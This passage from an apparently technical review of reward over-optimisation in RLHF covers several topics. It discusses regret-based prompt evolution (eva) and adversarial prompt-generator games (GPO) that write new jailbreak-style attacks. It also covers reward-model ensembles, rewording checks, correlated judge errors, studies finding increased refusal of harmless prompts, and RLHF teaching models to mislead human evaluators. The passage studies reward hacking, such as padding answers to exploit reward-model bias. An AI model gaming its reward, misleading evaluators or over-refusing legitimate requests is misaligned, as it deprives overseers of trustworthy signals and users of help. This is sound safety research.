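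Best minus worst can also overstate regret. Suppose 99 of 100 responses score 1.5 and the other scores −1.0. The spread is 2.5, as it was for the hard proof, but best minus average is only 0.025 and the policy has almost nothing left to learn. Ye and colleagues use best minus average when updating prompts throughout training and best minus worst when updating them between rounds, because each worked well in their experiments.

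Two prompts with the same spread of reward scores may not offer equal room for improvement. *InfAlign* (2024) took 100 responses to each of ten prompts and plotted each response's score against its rank. The relationship differed between prompts, so a two-point gap in score might span most of the responses to one prompt but only a few to another. This isn't necessarily a fault in the reward model, since responses to some prompts vary more in quality.

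Despite these problems, regret did best when Ye and colleagues compared criteria for choosing prompts. They started with a 9-billion-parameter policy trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which had a win rate of 51.6% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts. They then chose prompts by each criterion, had a model write variations on them, and trained the policy further.

| How they chose prompts | Win rate on Arena-Hard |
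|---|---|
| At random | 57.5% |
| Lowest average reward | 56.7% |
| Highest average reward | 58.5% |
| Highest variance of rewards | 54.8% |
| Largest gap between best and average | 60.0% |
| Largest gap between best and worst | 60.1% |

Low reward did no better than random choice, as expected from the argument about constants. The variance result is odd, because variance also measures spread. One possible reason is that prompts were sampled in proportion to each measure, and variance grows with the square of the gap, so a few extreme prompts would have dominated training. A benchmark average can rise while answers to one-word questions get worse, so the comparison does not show that selecting by regret avoids prompts with ranking errors.

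### Regret under a flawed reward

The guarantees of minimax regret apply only to the reward used to compute regret. This is not a problem in a maze, because the program can check whether the agent reached the goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume that the reward is reliable in mazes where the intended goal and the proxy goal diverge, but they acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in exactly these unusual cases.

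If the mouse had been rewarded for reaching the corner instead of the cheese, running to the cheese would have produced high regret whenever the cheese was outside the corner. The adversary would have selected those mazes, and training would have taught the mouse to ignore the cheese. A policy trained on the one-word question has the same problem, because the reward model gives higher scores to padded answers.

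A short calculation shows what is missing. Let e(x, y) be the proxy reward minus the gold reward, as before, and let y* be the response with the highest gold reward. Then

gold regret(x) ≤ proxy regret(x) + E_{y∼π}[e(x, y)] − e(x, y*).

Minimax regret training limits only the proxy regret. The other terms in the inequality measure how much more the reward model overrates the policy's responses than the best response, and the constant c(x) cancels. If the policy always pads its answer to the one-word question, its proxy regret is zero. The reward model overrates the padded reply by 4.0 and underrates the one-word answer by 1.5, so the upper bound on gold regret is 5.5. The actual gold regret is 3.0, the largest possible with these two responses.

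A search for high regret may favour prompts where the reward model is wrong, depending on how large the score gaps are on those prompts. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 2.5 means people should prefer the higher-scoring response 92% of the time, while a gap of 0.2 means 55%. If these probabilities are accurate, a search that favours large gaps will find prompts with fewer ranking errors than prompts chosen at random.

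Confident errors by the reward model reverse this advantage. Suppose that 5% of prompts need a short answer, and that a reward model biased towards length ranks the responses to all of them wrongly, with a gap of 2.5 between their scores. A fifth of the remaining prompts also have a gap of 2.5, and the rest have a gap of 0.5. Sampling prompts in proportion to the gap raises the share that need a short answer from 5% to 13%, and keeping only the prompts with the largest gap raises it to 21%. If a prompt generator then writes variations on these prompts, the reward model will also misrank responses to many of the new ones, and training will teach the policy to pad its answers to them.

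Drawing more responses per prompt doesn't solve the problem. As in best-of-n sampling, a larger sample is more likely to contain a response that the reward model badly overrates, and such a response inflates the estimate of regret.

Ye and colleagues treat the reward model as an oracle that stays fixed during training. They warn that their method can generate prompts unlike those the reward model was trained on, and that the reward model would then need continual retraining.

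## Evolving prompts to train the policy

Two systems from 2024 train a policy on evolving prompts. Game-theoretical Preference Optimization (GPO), by Zheng and colleagues, selects prompts by low reward, while Evolving Alignment via Asymmetric Self-Play (eva), by Ye and colleagues, selects them by high regret. Both aim to improve the policy, and both keep the source of reward fixed while the prompts change. Neither was designed to reduce over-optimisation, so their results provide only indirect evidence about it.

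### A game between two language models

GPO uses two separate language models, both built on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. One is the policy and the other is a prompt generator. Writing μ for the generator's distribution over prompts, the game is

max over π, min over μ of E_{x∼μ}[E_{y∼π}[r(x, y)] − D(x)].

Here r is the safety classifier's score, from 0 to 1, and D(x) is higher for prompts unlike those the generator has already written. The generator learns to write new kinds of prompts that draw unsafe responses. The policy cannot affect D(x), so it learns to raise r on whatever prompts it receives. The two models play a zero-sum game.

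The generator starts as a paraphraser. The team took harmful prompts from a public collection of attacks on chatbots, had Gemini 1.0 Pro rewrite each one in four ways, and trained the generator on 20,000 of the resulting pairs. The policy then trains for 200 steps of PPO on the generator's prompts, the generator trains for 400 steps against the policy, and the cycle repeats.

The diversity score D(x) combines two measures of similarity to earlier prompts. One counts shared sequences of one to five words, and the other compares sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Without this score, the generator settled on a single attack, turning both a question about the effects of LSD and a question about assembling a bomb into the same question about disposing of a body. With the score, it turned the LSD question into one about combining acid with cannabis, and the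 bomb question into a request for bomb-making forums.

The KL penalty works differently here than in ordinary RLHF, because each round measures divergence from the previous round's policy instead of the original one. If a round reached its exact optimum, it would multiply the probability of every response by e^(r/β) and rescale. After T such rounds, the policy would be

π_T(y | x) ∝ π_0(y | x) · exp(T · r(x, y) / β),

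which is what a single round would produce with the penalty reduced to β/T. Suppose that β is 0.1 and the classifier overrates one response by 0.2. One round makes that response e², or about 7, times too likely relative to its rivals. Ten rounds make it e²⁰, or about 485 million, times too likely. Real rounds stop well short of the optimum, but the penalty still limits only how fast the policy moves, not how far it can go.

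### What the convergence theorem covers

Zheng and colleagues prove that the game approaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither model could do better by changing only its own behaviour. They measure the distance from equilibrium by adding up what each model could still gain by switching to its best strategy. After T rounds, this distance is at most a constant divided by √T, so quadrupling the number of rounds halves the bound.

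The proof covers an idealised version of the algorithm in which both models start from uniform distributions, every update reaches its exact optimum, and the final policy is the average over all rounds instead of the last one. With rewards between 0 and 1, the policy's part of the gap is at most √(2 log|Y| / T), where |Y| is the number of possible responses and T is the number of rounds. The experiments allowed 512 tokens per response and Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000, so log|Y| is about 5,300. This part of the bound would therefore fall below 0.1 only after about a million rounds.

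Even with unlimited rounds, the theorem would not explain why adversarial prompts help. In the idealised algorithm, the policy's update on a prompt is the same however often the generator sends it, so any generator that gave every prompt a nonzero probability would lead to the same policy. The benefit must come from factors the theorem leaves out, such as the limited number of training steps and the way training on one prompt changes the answers to others.

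The equilibrium also depends only on the classifier's score, with no penalty for distance from the original policy. A policy that reaches it has fully optimised the proxy and gives the highest-scoring responses to the prompts it receives, including any that the classifier scores highly by mistake.

### Results on harmful prompts

Zheng and colleagues compared GPO with ordinary RLHF over the same number of training steps. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that led to an unsafe response. The last column covers jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's training.

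| Training | Anthropic red-teaming prompts | BeaverTails | ToxicChat | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 30.2% | 34.2% | 37.5% | 23.4% |
| RLHF | 10.9% | 8.3% | 24.1% | 16.7% |
| GPO without the diversity score | 9.3% | 7.8% | 21.9% | 15.4% |
| GPO | 4.5% | 3.4% | 14.4% | 10.4% |

The game alone added little to RLHF. On BeaverTails, for example, the difference was about three responses out of 700. With the diversity score added, the share of unsafe responses was 38 to 58% lower than with RLHF, in relative terms. But the team did not train a policy on equally diverse but non-adversarial prompts, so the gain may come from diversity alone.

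The attacks the game produced are better evidence for it. The team used each generator to rewrite the Anthropic prompts and sent the results to three other models. Attacks from a generator trained against a fixed policy succeeded 37.7% of the time, and adding the diversity score lowered this to 33.6%. Attacks from the full game's generator succeeded 48.6% of the time. Training against a policy that kept improving seems to have led this generator to attacks that work more widely.

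All four test sets consist of harmful prompts, so a policy that refused every request would have scored very well. The measurements also depend on Llama-Guard, a classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe, which Zheng and colleagues also name as a common source of the training reward. If it supplied the reward in these experiments, the table shows proxy reward on new prompts, and a policy that exploited the classifier's mistakes would look safer than it was.

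### Rewriting the prompts with the widest spread

The other system, eva, handles general requests instead of attacks. It has no trained generator. Each round has four steps:

1. The policy gives six responses to each prompt and the reward model scores them. The prompt's informativeness is the highest score minus the lowest.
2. The algorithm draws a quarter of the prompts, with probability in proportion to informativeness.
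3. A language model rewrites each of these in several ways. Some versions add constraints or reasoning steps, and others move the prompt to a new topic. The next training set is 80% rewritten prompts and 20% original ones.
4. The policy responds to the new set, the reward model scores the responses, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the best and worst response to each prompt.

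The algorithm measures informativeness on the original prompt, then trains on the rewritten prompt without first checking that the rewritten prompt's spread is also wide. An online version rewrites prompts throughout training. After every batch of eight, it takes the four most informative prompts, writes four variations on each and stores the variations for later batches.

Ye and colleagues started with Gemma-2-9B, 10,000 mostly human-written prompts from the public dataset UltraFeedback, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model. They tested the policies on Arena-Hard, where one GPT-4 model judges whether an answer beats that of an older GPT-4 model. The starting policy won 41.3% of comparisons. One round of DPO raised this to 51.6%, and a round of eva raised it to 60.1%.

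The eva experiments also used RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. Training on the original 10,000 human prompts gave a win rate of 52.6%. The online version of eva reached 62.4% after training on 30,000 prompts, all either taken from those 10,000 or evolved from them. RLOO with 60,000 human prompts reached 62.7%, so eva came close with a sixth of the human prompts.

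### How much each step contributes

The rise from 51.6% to 60.1% compares one round of training with two, so some of it may come from training longer. The ablations, in which the team changed or removed parts of the method, give a better idea of what each step adds. All the models below except the first had a second round of DPO. AlpacaEval is another benchmark judged by a model, and its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

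| Prompts in the second round | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| No second round | 51.6% | 55.01% |
| Informative prompts, not rewritten | 55.3% | 54.22% |
| Random prompts, rewritten | 57.5% | 53.43% |
| Informative prompts, rewritten (eva) | 60.1% | 55.35% |
| Uninformative prompts, rewritten (inverted weights) | 52.3% | 53.84% |
| New human prompts | 59.8% | 55.74% |

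On Arena-Hard, more training on informative prompts added 3.7 points, and rewriting those prompts added another 4.8. Choosing informative prompts instead of random ones added 2.6 points, but this gain is uncertain because the team used one random seed and a win rate on 500 questions has a sampling error of about 2 points. Rewritten prompts beat new human prompts by only 0.3 points with DPO, but by 1.2 to 6.1 points with three related methods.

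Inverting the weights favours prompts whose six responses all score about the same. The preference labels in the training pairs would then be close to random, which may explain the poor result.

Better reward models led to larger gains, although the differences were small. Replacing the reward model with one of 27 billion parameters raised the Arena-Hard result from 60.1% to 60.3% and the length-controlled result from 55.35% to 56.12%. With SPPO, another preference method, increasing the reward model's size from 0.4 to 8 billion parameters raised the Arena-Hard result from 58.9% to 60.2%. Larger reward models also did better in Gao and colleagues' experiments, which used a fixed set of prompts. The comparison does not show whether evolving the prompts makes reward model quality matter more or less.

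### Longer answers and flat arithmetic scores

A model judge is a separate check on the reward model, but the two may share a bias. If both overrate long answers, a policy that learns to pad its answers will score higher on both the proxy reward and the benchmark. Average answer length on Arena-Hard rose by 20% in the first round of DPO and by another 13% with eva. On AlpacaEval, eva raised the ordinary win rate by 3.9 points, from 51.68% to 55.53%, but the length-controlled win rate by only 0.3 points.

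Padding can't explain all of the improvement, however. With RLOO, the length-controlled win rate rose from 54.23% to 61.04%, so most of the improvement remained after correcting for length. Training on new human prompts lengthened answers almost as much as eva did, which suggests that the reward model or DPO caused the lengthening, not the rewriting of prompts. In a run with 20,000 prompts per round, answers became slightly shorter over the second and third rounds of eva while the Arena-Hard win rate went up.

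Over successive rounds, eva also selected and produced more prompts about mathematics and coding. This could be sensible if the policy solves such problems only some of the time, because its responses then vary widely in quality. It could also happen if the reward model gave very different scores to equally good solutions. Either way, the reward model has to score a growing share of mathematics and code, a shift the developer didn't choose.

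The judge's ratings for mathematics, reasoning and coding improved over these rounds, but scores on tests with checkable answers did not improve to the same extent. After DPO and a round of eva, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 24.6% to 24.3%, and accuracy on a harder variant fell from 18.5% to 18.0%. With SPPO instead of DPO, both scores rose by about half a point. These results are hard to interpret because 25% is low for a model of this kind and may reflect the format of its answers, but they give no sign that the policy became better at arithmetic.

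Ye and colleagues treat the reward model as an oracle, but they list its possible inaccuracy on evolved prompts among the reasons their gains shrink in later rounds. They also warn that inaccurate rewards could reinforce biases or hallucinations.

None of these figures measures ranking errors, so they don't show whether eva made the policy exploit the reward model more or less. To find out, an experimenter could train two policies with the same reward model, one on fixed prompts and one on evolving prompts, and compare their gold rewards at the same proxy reward. If the policy trained on evolving prompts had the higher gold reward, it would have exploited the reward model less.

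### How wider prompts could help

Evolving prompts can still plausibly reduce over-optimisation, even with a fixed reward model, because some exploits work only on a narrow set of prompts. Suppose that adding a bulleted summary raises the score by 0.5 on requests for an explanation and lowers it by 1 on everything else. If 90% of the training prompts ask for an explanation, always adding a summary raises the average score by 0.35, so training encourages the habit. If only half do, it lowers the average score by 0.25, and training discourages the habit.

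This protection has limits. A policy that can tell the two kinds of prompt apart will add summaries only where they raise the reward. If the reward model overrates summaries on every prompt, using more kinds of prompt will not discourage the policy from writing summaries.

A second argument, suggested by Zheng and colleagues, is that training on a fixed set of prompts may stall because the reward model loses its ability to tell the responses apart. In the earlier example of regressional failure, the gold reward had a variance of 1 and the error 0.5, so an extra point of proxy reward predicted two thirds of a point of gold reward. As the policy masters the old prompts, its responses become more alike in quality. If the gold reward's variance falls to 0.1 and the error's stays the same, an extra point of proxy reward predicts only 0.17 points of gold reward, and the policy is mostly learning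 the reward model's errors.

New prompts on which the responses differ in quality would restore the better rate if the reward model were as accurate on them as on the old ones. If the error variance on the new prompts were 5, an extra point of proxy reward would again predict only 0.17 points of gold reward.

The most favourable evidence for evolving prompts comes from the runs with 20,000 prompts per round. Ye and colleagues trained one policy with DPO on new human prompts in every round, and its win rate on Arena-Hard fell from 53.2% to 47.0% and then to 46.8%. A second policy had the same first round followed by three rounds of eva, and its win rate rose to 59.5%, 60.0% and then 61.4%.

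A shortage of varied prompts is unlikely to have caused the falling curve, although the fall looks like over-optimisation and eva seems to have prevented it. The three rounds used the same 60,000 human prompts as a single-round run that reached a win rate of 58.9%. With 10,000 new human prompts per round, the win rate instead rose from 51.6% to 59.8% and then 61.2%. The team did not search widely for good training settings, and it suggests that repeated training may have made the network less able to learn. It reports win rates and answer lengths for these runs but not the proxy reward, so readers cannot tell whether that reward was still rising as the answers got worse.

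### Attacks scored against human choices

A prompt generator can also work without a reward model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment*, start from comparisons in which people chose the less harmful of two responses. An attacker model writes eight variations x′ on each prompt, and the algorithm scores every variation by

log[π(y_rejected | x′) / π(y_chosen | x′)] − α · log[π_ref(y_rejected | x′) / π_ref(y_chosen | x′)].

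The first term is large when the variation makes the policy more likely to give the response that people rejected. The second term subtracts a fraction α of the same quantity, computed for the original policy. The attacker then trains on its best and worst variations. The policy trains with DPO on the best variation, paired with the two original responses.

With α = 1, the formula also equals the implicit DPO reward of the rejected response minus that of the chosen one, divided by β. A positive value means that the implicit reward is higher for the response people rejected, so the attacker is searching for ranking errors. The human choices provide evidence about the gold reward that GPO and eva lack.

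That evidence is reliable only if people would still prefer the same response after the prompt changes. If the attacker turns a question about making poison into one about storing cleaning products safely, a refusal is no longer the better response, but the algorithm would still train the policy to refuse.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on Mistral-7B. The table includes a version in which a reward model scores the attacks and another in which the attacker never learns.

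| Training | Direct harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 20.0% |
| DPO | 32.5% | 29.3% |
| Attacker that never learns | 31.3% | 31.6% |
| Attacks scored by a reward model | 22.5% | 38.4% |
| Full method | 11.3% | 40.9% |

The safest policy refused twice as many harmless prompts as the original. Both versions with a learning attacker refused more than the one with a fixed attacker, so the evolving prompts seem to have contributed to the increase. On this model, attacks became less successful, but answers to ordinary requests became less useful, a loss that test sets with only harmful prompts can't reveal. On Llama-3-8B, which had already had safety training, refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 44.0% to 45.6%, and safety also improved less.

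Wang and colleagues conclude that scoring attacks without a reward model prevents reward hacking, but their evidence is thin. GPT-4o judged the full method's responses less harmful than the original model's on 50 of 60 prompts, compared with 46 for the version with a reward model. The full method used α = 0.2, the best of six values. The other five all did worse than the version with a reward model, and α = 1, which targets ranking errors in the implicit reward, did worst, with 39 of 60. The results also do not change smoothly with α, so the success at 0.2 may be partly luck.

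### Later systems and where their rewards come from

In much of the later work, the prompt generator writes problems with definite answers. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes systems in which a challenger writes problems and a solver answers them. The reward comes either from a verifier (a program or model that checks the answer) or from self-consistency (agreement among the solver's own answers).

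*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) applies this to mathematical optimisation, with one model in both roles. It discards problems that the solver always gets right and those it never gets right, including impossible ones. It also compares each answer only with others to the same prompt, which removes differences in reward scale between prompts. If a preference model supplied the reward, the same comparison would cancel the constant c(x).

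Labelling tasks by self-consistency reintroduces the problem of an imperfect proxy. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) derives a label for each generated task by combining several of the solver's responses. Suppose the label is the majority answer, and the solver gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. The majority of nine responses is then wrong 73% of the time, and training on those labels would make the wrong answer more common. A generator that targets problems on which the solver's answers disagree would produce many cases like this.

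*INFUSER* (2026) rewards the generator for improving the solver's performance on a target set of tasks, not for making problems difficult, so early problems can be easy if easy ones help. This design could discourage exploits, because a problem that taught the solver a bad habit would lower its performance on the target tasks and so reduce the generator's reward. This would work only if performance were measured independently of the reward that the solver trains on. If one reward model supplied both the performance measure and the solver's reward, the generator could be rewarded for teaching the solver to exploit that model.

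*J-Zero* (2026) is closer to GPO, since its challenger writes tasks that lower the reward for the solver's responses. Unlike GPO, it also trains the judge that provides the reward, on the grounds that a fixed reward model may limit how far the solver can improve. The judge trains with the Bradley–Terry loss on preference pairs that the system constructs. If those pairs depended on the judge's existing preferences, a judge that overrated padded answers could produce pairs that favour padding and then train on them.

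## Signals that the reward model is wrong

Finding a reward model's ranking errors requires evidence about the gold reward, which the proxy scores don't contain. Developers can get this evidence from disagreement among several reward models, verdicts that change when the text is reworded, a stronger model's judgments, or new human labels. A measure of unfamiliarity, such as the energy score of LeVine and colleagues, is weaker evidence because a reward model can be right about an unfamiliar response and wrong about a familiar one.

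### Disagreement among reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same responses. If its members rank two responses to a prompt differently, at least one member is wrong, and a developer can detect this without new labels. To measure the disagreement, the developer can compute each member's lead, r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂), and take the standard deviation across members. The subtraction cancels the constant c(x) that each member may add to all its scores for a prompt. Differences in these constants could otherwise look like disagreement.

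Early work on language models used ensembles mainly to make the training reward safer. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment of Gao and colleagues with public models. A reward model with 7 billion parameters provided the gold reward and labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In one version of the data, the team flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. They trained five proxies on identical data, mostly with 44 million parameters each, changing only the random seed, which set the initial values of the output layer and the order of the examples.

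The team compared three ways of combining the five scores: their mean, the lowest of the five, and the mean minus λ times their variance. With best-of-n up to n = 12,500, all three raised the final gold reward by about 30% over the average single proxy when the labels were clean, and by up to about 75% when they were noisy. Taking the lowest score or penalising variance prevented over-optimisation in both cases, but taking the mean did not when the labels were noisy.

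With PPO and no KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented the decline with no notable loss of gold reward, whereas a single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which reduced the gold reward. Adding a fourth member to the ensemble helped noticeably, but a fifth added little.

An ensemble of five reward models takes five training runs, and every response needs five scores. Members can share most of their parameters to save memory. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that ten reward models built on a 2-billion-parameter model take up roughly 90 GB when stored separately and 9.34 GB as ten output layers on one shared network. But sharing a network also makes the members more likely to share errors.

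### Errors that every member shares

Coste and colleagues' proxy reward models all started from the same pretrained network. Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether this matters. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each one five times per task, giving 25 reward models for each size and task. These models were almost equally accurate on familiar data, but two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best.

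The more varied ensembles worked better. On summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-n with a single 3-billion-parameter reward model beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. An ensemble whose members shared their pretraining reached 87.3%, and one whose members were pretrained separately reached 90%. With PPO, the gold reward still fell in many runs that used a single reward model, and occasionally in runs that used an ensemble of separately pretrained models.

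Some habits became more common in the policy's outputs under every kind of reward-model ensemble. About 8% of the chatbot responses in the comparison data were lists, but after PPO against an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately, about half of the policy's responses were. Summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage they shared with the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. The ensemble members all scored these changes as improvements, so the problem could not be detected from disagreement between them.

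Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for close decisions but underestimate it far from the training data. The same problem appears in the earlier case of explanations with worked examples. Five straight lines fitted to answers with one or two worked examples would all still be rising at ten worked examples, where the gold reward is zero.

They reached a less favourable conclusion than Coste and colleagues, and the difference in labels may partly explain why. Randomly flipped labels don't favour lists or long answers, so they don't teach the five reward models a shared bias, but human preferences can. Both experiments date from 2023 and used reward models that are small by current standards, but the problem of shared errors doesn't depend on size.

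The table illustrates this with the one-word question from earlier and, for comparison, a hard proof. It gives invented leads from three reward models and the gold reward.

| Comparison | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Standard deviation | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded reply over the one-word answer | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 0.16 | −3.0 |
| Correct proof over a flawed one | 4.0 | 4.0 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

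Searching for prompts on which the models disagree would select the proof, where the average ranking is already right, and miss the one-word question, where all three models are wrong. The cautious rules don't correct that error either, because the lowest lead for the padded reply is still 2.3, and subtracting half the variance only reduces the mean lead from 2.50 to 2.49.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out the general case. Suppose that each of J reward models makes an error c + u, where c is common to all of them and u is independent for each one. Then

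variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J.

If both variances are 1, the average error of five models has variance 1.2, and using a hundred models only reduces this to 1.01. The disagreement formula doesn't contain c. Training the members to agree would remove the disagreement but not the common error.

Disagreement among reward models has been a poor guide to which comparisons people should label. According to Afrin and Shihab, Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving found in 2022 that using an ensemble to choose comparisons did no better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that their reward models were too alike because they shared a pretrained network.

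### Newer estimates of uncertainty

Ensembles remain the predominant way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, according to *RewardUQ* (2026). Later work has connected the rules for combining scores and looked for cheaper alternatives. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the three rules of Coste and colleagues from a single cautious reward,

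r̃(x, y) = −β log E[e^(−r/β)],

where the average runs over the possible scores of a response. A very large β gives the mean and a β near zero gives the lowest score. In between, the formula is approximately the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. For scores of 3, 3 and 0, the mean is 2, the lowest score is 0, and the formula with β = 1 gives 1.0. If all three models wrongly give a score of 3, the result is 3 for every β.

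Other methods use one reward model that also predicts its own uncertainty. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) predicts a distribution of rewards for each response and penalises uncertain ones during training. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) estimates a range for each score and calibrates it so that a known share of rewards should fall inside. Both avoid the extra computation of an ensemble, but they still learn from the available labels. If citations and accuracy always occur together in the comparisons, the reward model cannot learn from that data to be uncertain about citations.

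### Rewording with the meaning kept

Inconsistent rankings from a single reward model are also a sign of error. Rewording a prompt and both responses without changing their meaning shouldn't change which response is better. If the model's ranking reverses, it must therefore be wrong for one of the two versions. If rewording reverses 20% of rankings, the error rate averaged over the two versions is at least 10%. This check requires no human labels, but it doesn't show which version is ranked wrongly.

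*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 such changes to the comparisons in RewardBench. Some were simple edits, such as adding quotation marks around the text. Others imitated real noise, such as typing errors, or had Llama 3 paraphrase everything. A third group targeted particular subjects. In the mathematics data, for example, the final answer was always in a box in correct solutions and under a heading in wrong ones. Swapping these formats reduced one reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, so its scores had depended partly on the format.

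All ten of the leading reward models in the test lost accuracy, and some fell below 50% on the harsher changes. Among the seven that output scores, the model that was originally the most accurate no longer ranked first under 18 of the 28 changes.

The team also trained a reward model to give similar scores to a response and its paraphrase, by adding a penalty proportional to the squared difference between the two scores. The table compares it with a standard reward model trained on the same data.

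| Prompts | Standard, original text | Standard, changed text | With penalty, original text | With penalty, changed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Coding and mathematics | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty helped with changes other than paraphrasing but reduced accuracy somewhat on the original text. On safety prompts, the reward model was less accurate with the penalty on both versions of the text. The final method paraphrased only responses because paraphrasing prompts as well had given worse results in preliminary trials.

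Rewording takes little work, since a language model can write the variations and the reward model only has to score them. But it can't expose an error that the reward model repeats on the reworded text. A paraphrase of a padded reply is usually still longer than a paraphrase of a one-word answer, so a reward model biased towards length would give the same wrong ranking twice. Rewording can also raise false alarms. If a paraphrase drops the word "briefly" from a prompt, the reward model may be right to change its ranking. Wu and colleagues checked only a small sample of their automatic changes by hand and don't guarantee that the changes preserved meaning.

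### A stronger model as judge

A developer can also ask a more capable language model which of two responses is better and flag the pairs where its answer differs from the reward model's. This is more expensive than scoring the responses with the reward model, especially if each pair is judged several times. In one evaluation, Eisenstein and colleagues had a large PaLM 2 model compare each pair 16 times, eight times in each order, to reduce the effect of the responses' position. They used this method only for their largest reward models because it was so expensive.

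In the same evaluation, the amount of over-optimisation detected under PPO depended on the judge. The main gold standard was a larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons as the proxies. PaLM 2, which had not been trained on those comparisons, detected more over-optimisation, so the larger reward model had apparently missed some of it.

Shared errors can even make such a judge look better than it is. Suppose the reward model ranks 20% of pairs wrongly and the judge 10%. If their errors are independent, they differ on 26% of pairs, and the reward model is wrong on 69% of these. The judge misses 10% of the reward model's errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they differ on only 14% of pairs, and the reward model is wrong on 86% of these. A spot check of the pairs where they differ would make this second judge seem more reliable, even though it misses 40% of the reward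 model's errors.

Current models do tend to err together. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 comparisons from RewardBench 2. Each was right on 91 to 93% of them, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. To express this as a number of independent judges, the team uses

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 count as 1.4. Ten judging set-ups built from five smaller open models had a correlation of 0.21 on a larger sample and counted as 3.5. (These figures describe how much averaging reduces random variation. They do not predict the accuracy of a majority vote.)

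Using judges from different companies may not make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between accurate models and between models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 across companies, almost the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. The correlation between their frontier and smaller models was only 0.07, so a weaker judge can add independent evidence. But adding five of the smaller models to six frontier models gave a less accurate majority vote (91.5%) than the first three frontier models alone (93.3%).

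Wrong reference labels may account for part of the correlation. Suppose three independent judges are each right 95% of the time, and 3% of the labels are wrong. All three judges will usually be marked wrong on the mislabelled pairs, which produces a measured correlation of about 0.33 between their errors. Hossain and colleagues randomly flipped up to 10% of the labels for their smaller models and found little change, but those models make so many errors of their own that the test is weaker evidence about the frontier judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) similarly reports that two kinds of automated judge agreed with each other more than with human labels. The possible causes it lists include unstated labelling conventions and disagreement among the human raters.

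When developers use an imperfect judge as the gold standard, the judge's errors look like errors shared by every model they test. Afrin and Shihab compared two stronger judges from different model families and found that the judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Replacing one judge with the other could therefore reverse many of the findings about which responses to open-ended prompts the reward model overrates.

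### Fresh human labels

New human labels are the most direct evidence about human preferences. A person compares two responses, and a developer checks whether the reward model ranks them the same way. One label isn't conclusive, because people disagree. InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which is about what one would expect if each chose the response most contractors prefer 84% of the time. On that assumption, a majority of five independent contractors would choose that response about 97% of the time.

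Labels are expensive, and random sampling needs many of them to find rare errors. If an error affects 0.5% of prompts, a thousand random prompts would include about five examples, which could easily go unnoticed among ordinary disagreements. A prompt generator would be useful if it could raise the share of affected prompts before people start labelling.

More labels help only if most people judge correctly. If 60% of people prefer an answer because of an invented statistic, a majority vote of five people chooses it 68% of the time, and a larger group chooses it more often. The reward model can then predict human choices perfectly and still give false answers higher scores. This is a ranking error if the gold reward is defined as what people would choose if they knew the facts, but not if it is defined as what they choose in a few minutes.

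### When people approve wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this gap on tasks with known answers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. A policy based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 answered two-choice questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choices. A 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote short programs. The team had people judge both policies' outputs before and after training with PPO.

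The question-answering policy was trained once with a reward model fitted to earlier human judgements of arguments for answers, and once with a general reward model fitted to preferences from Chatbot Arena, where users compare chatbots. There was too little human data to train a reward model for programs. Evaluators in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests, so a program was rewarded if it passed the two simplest tests in the dataset.

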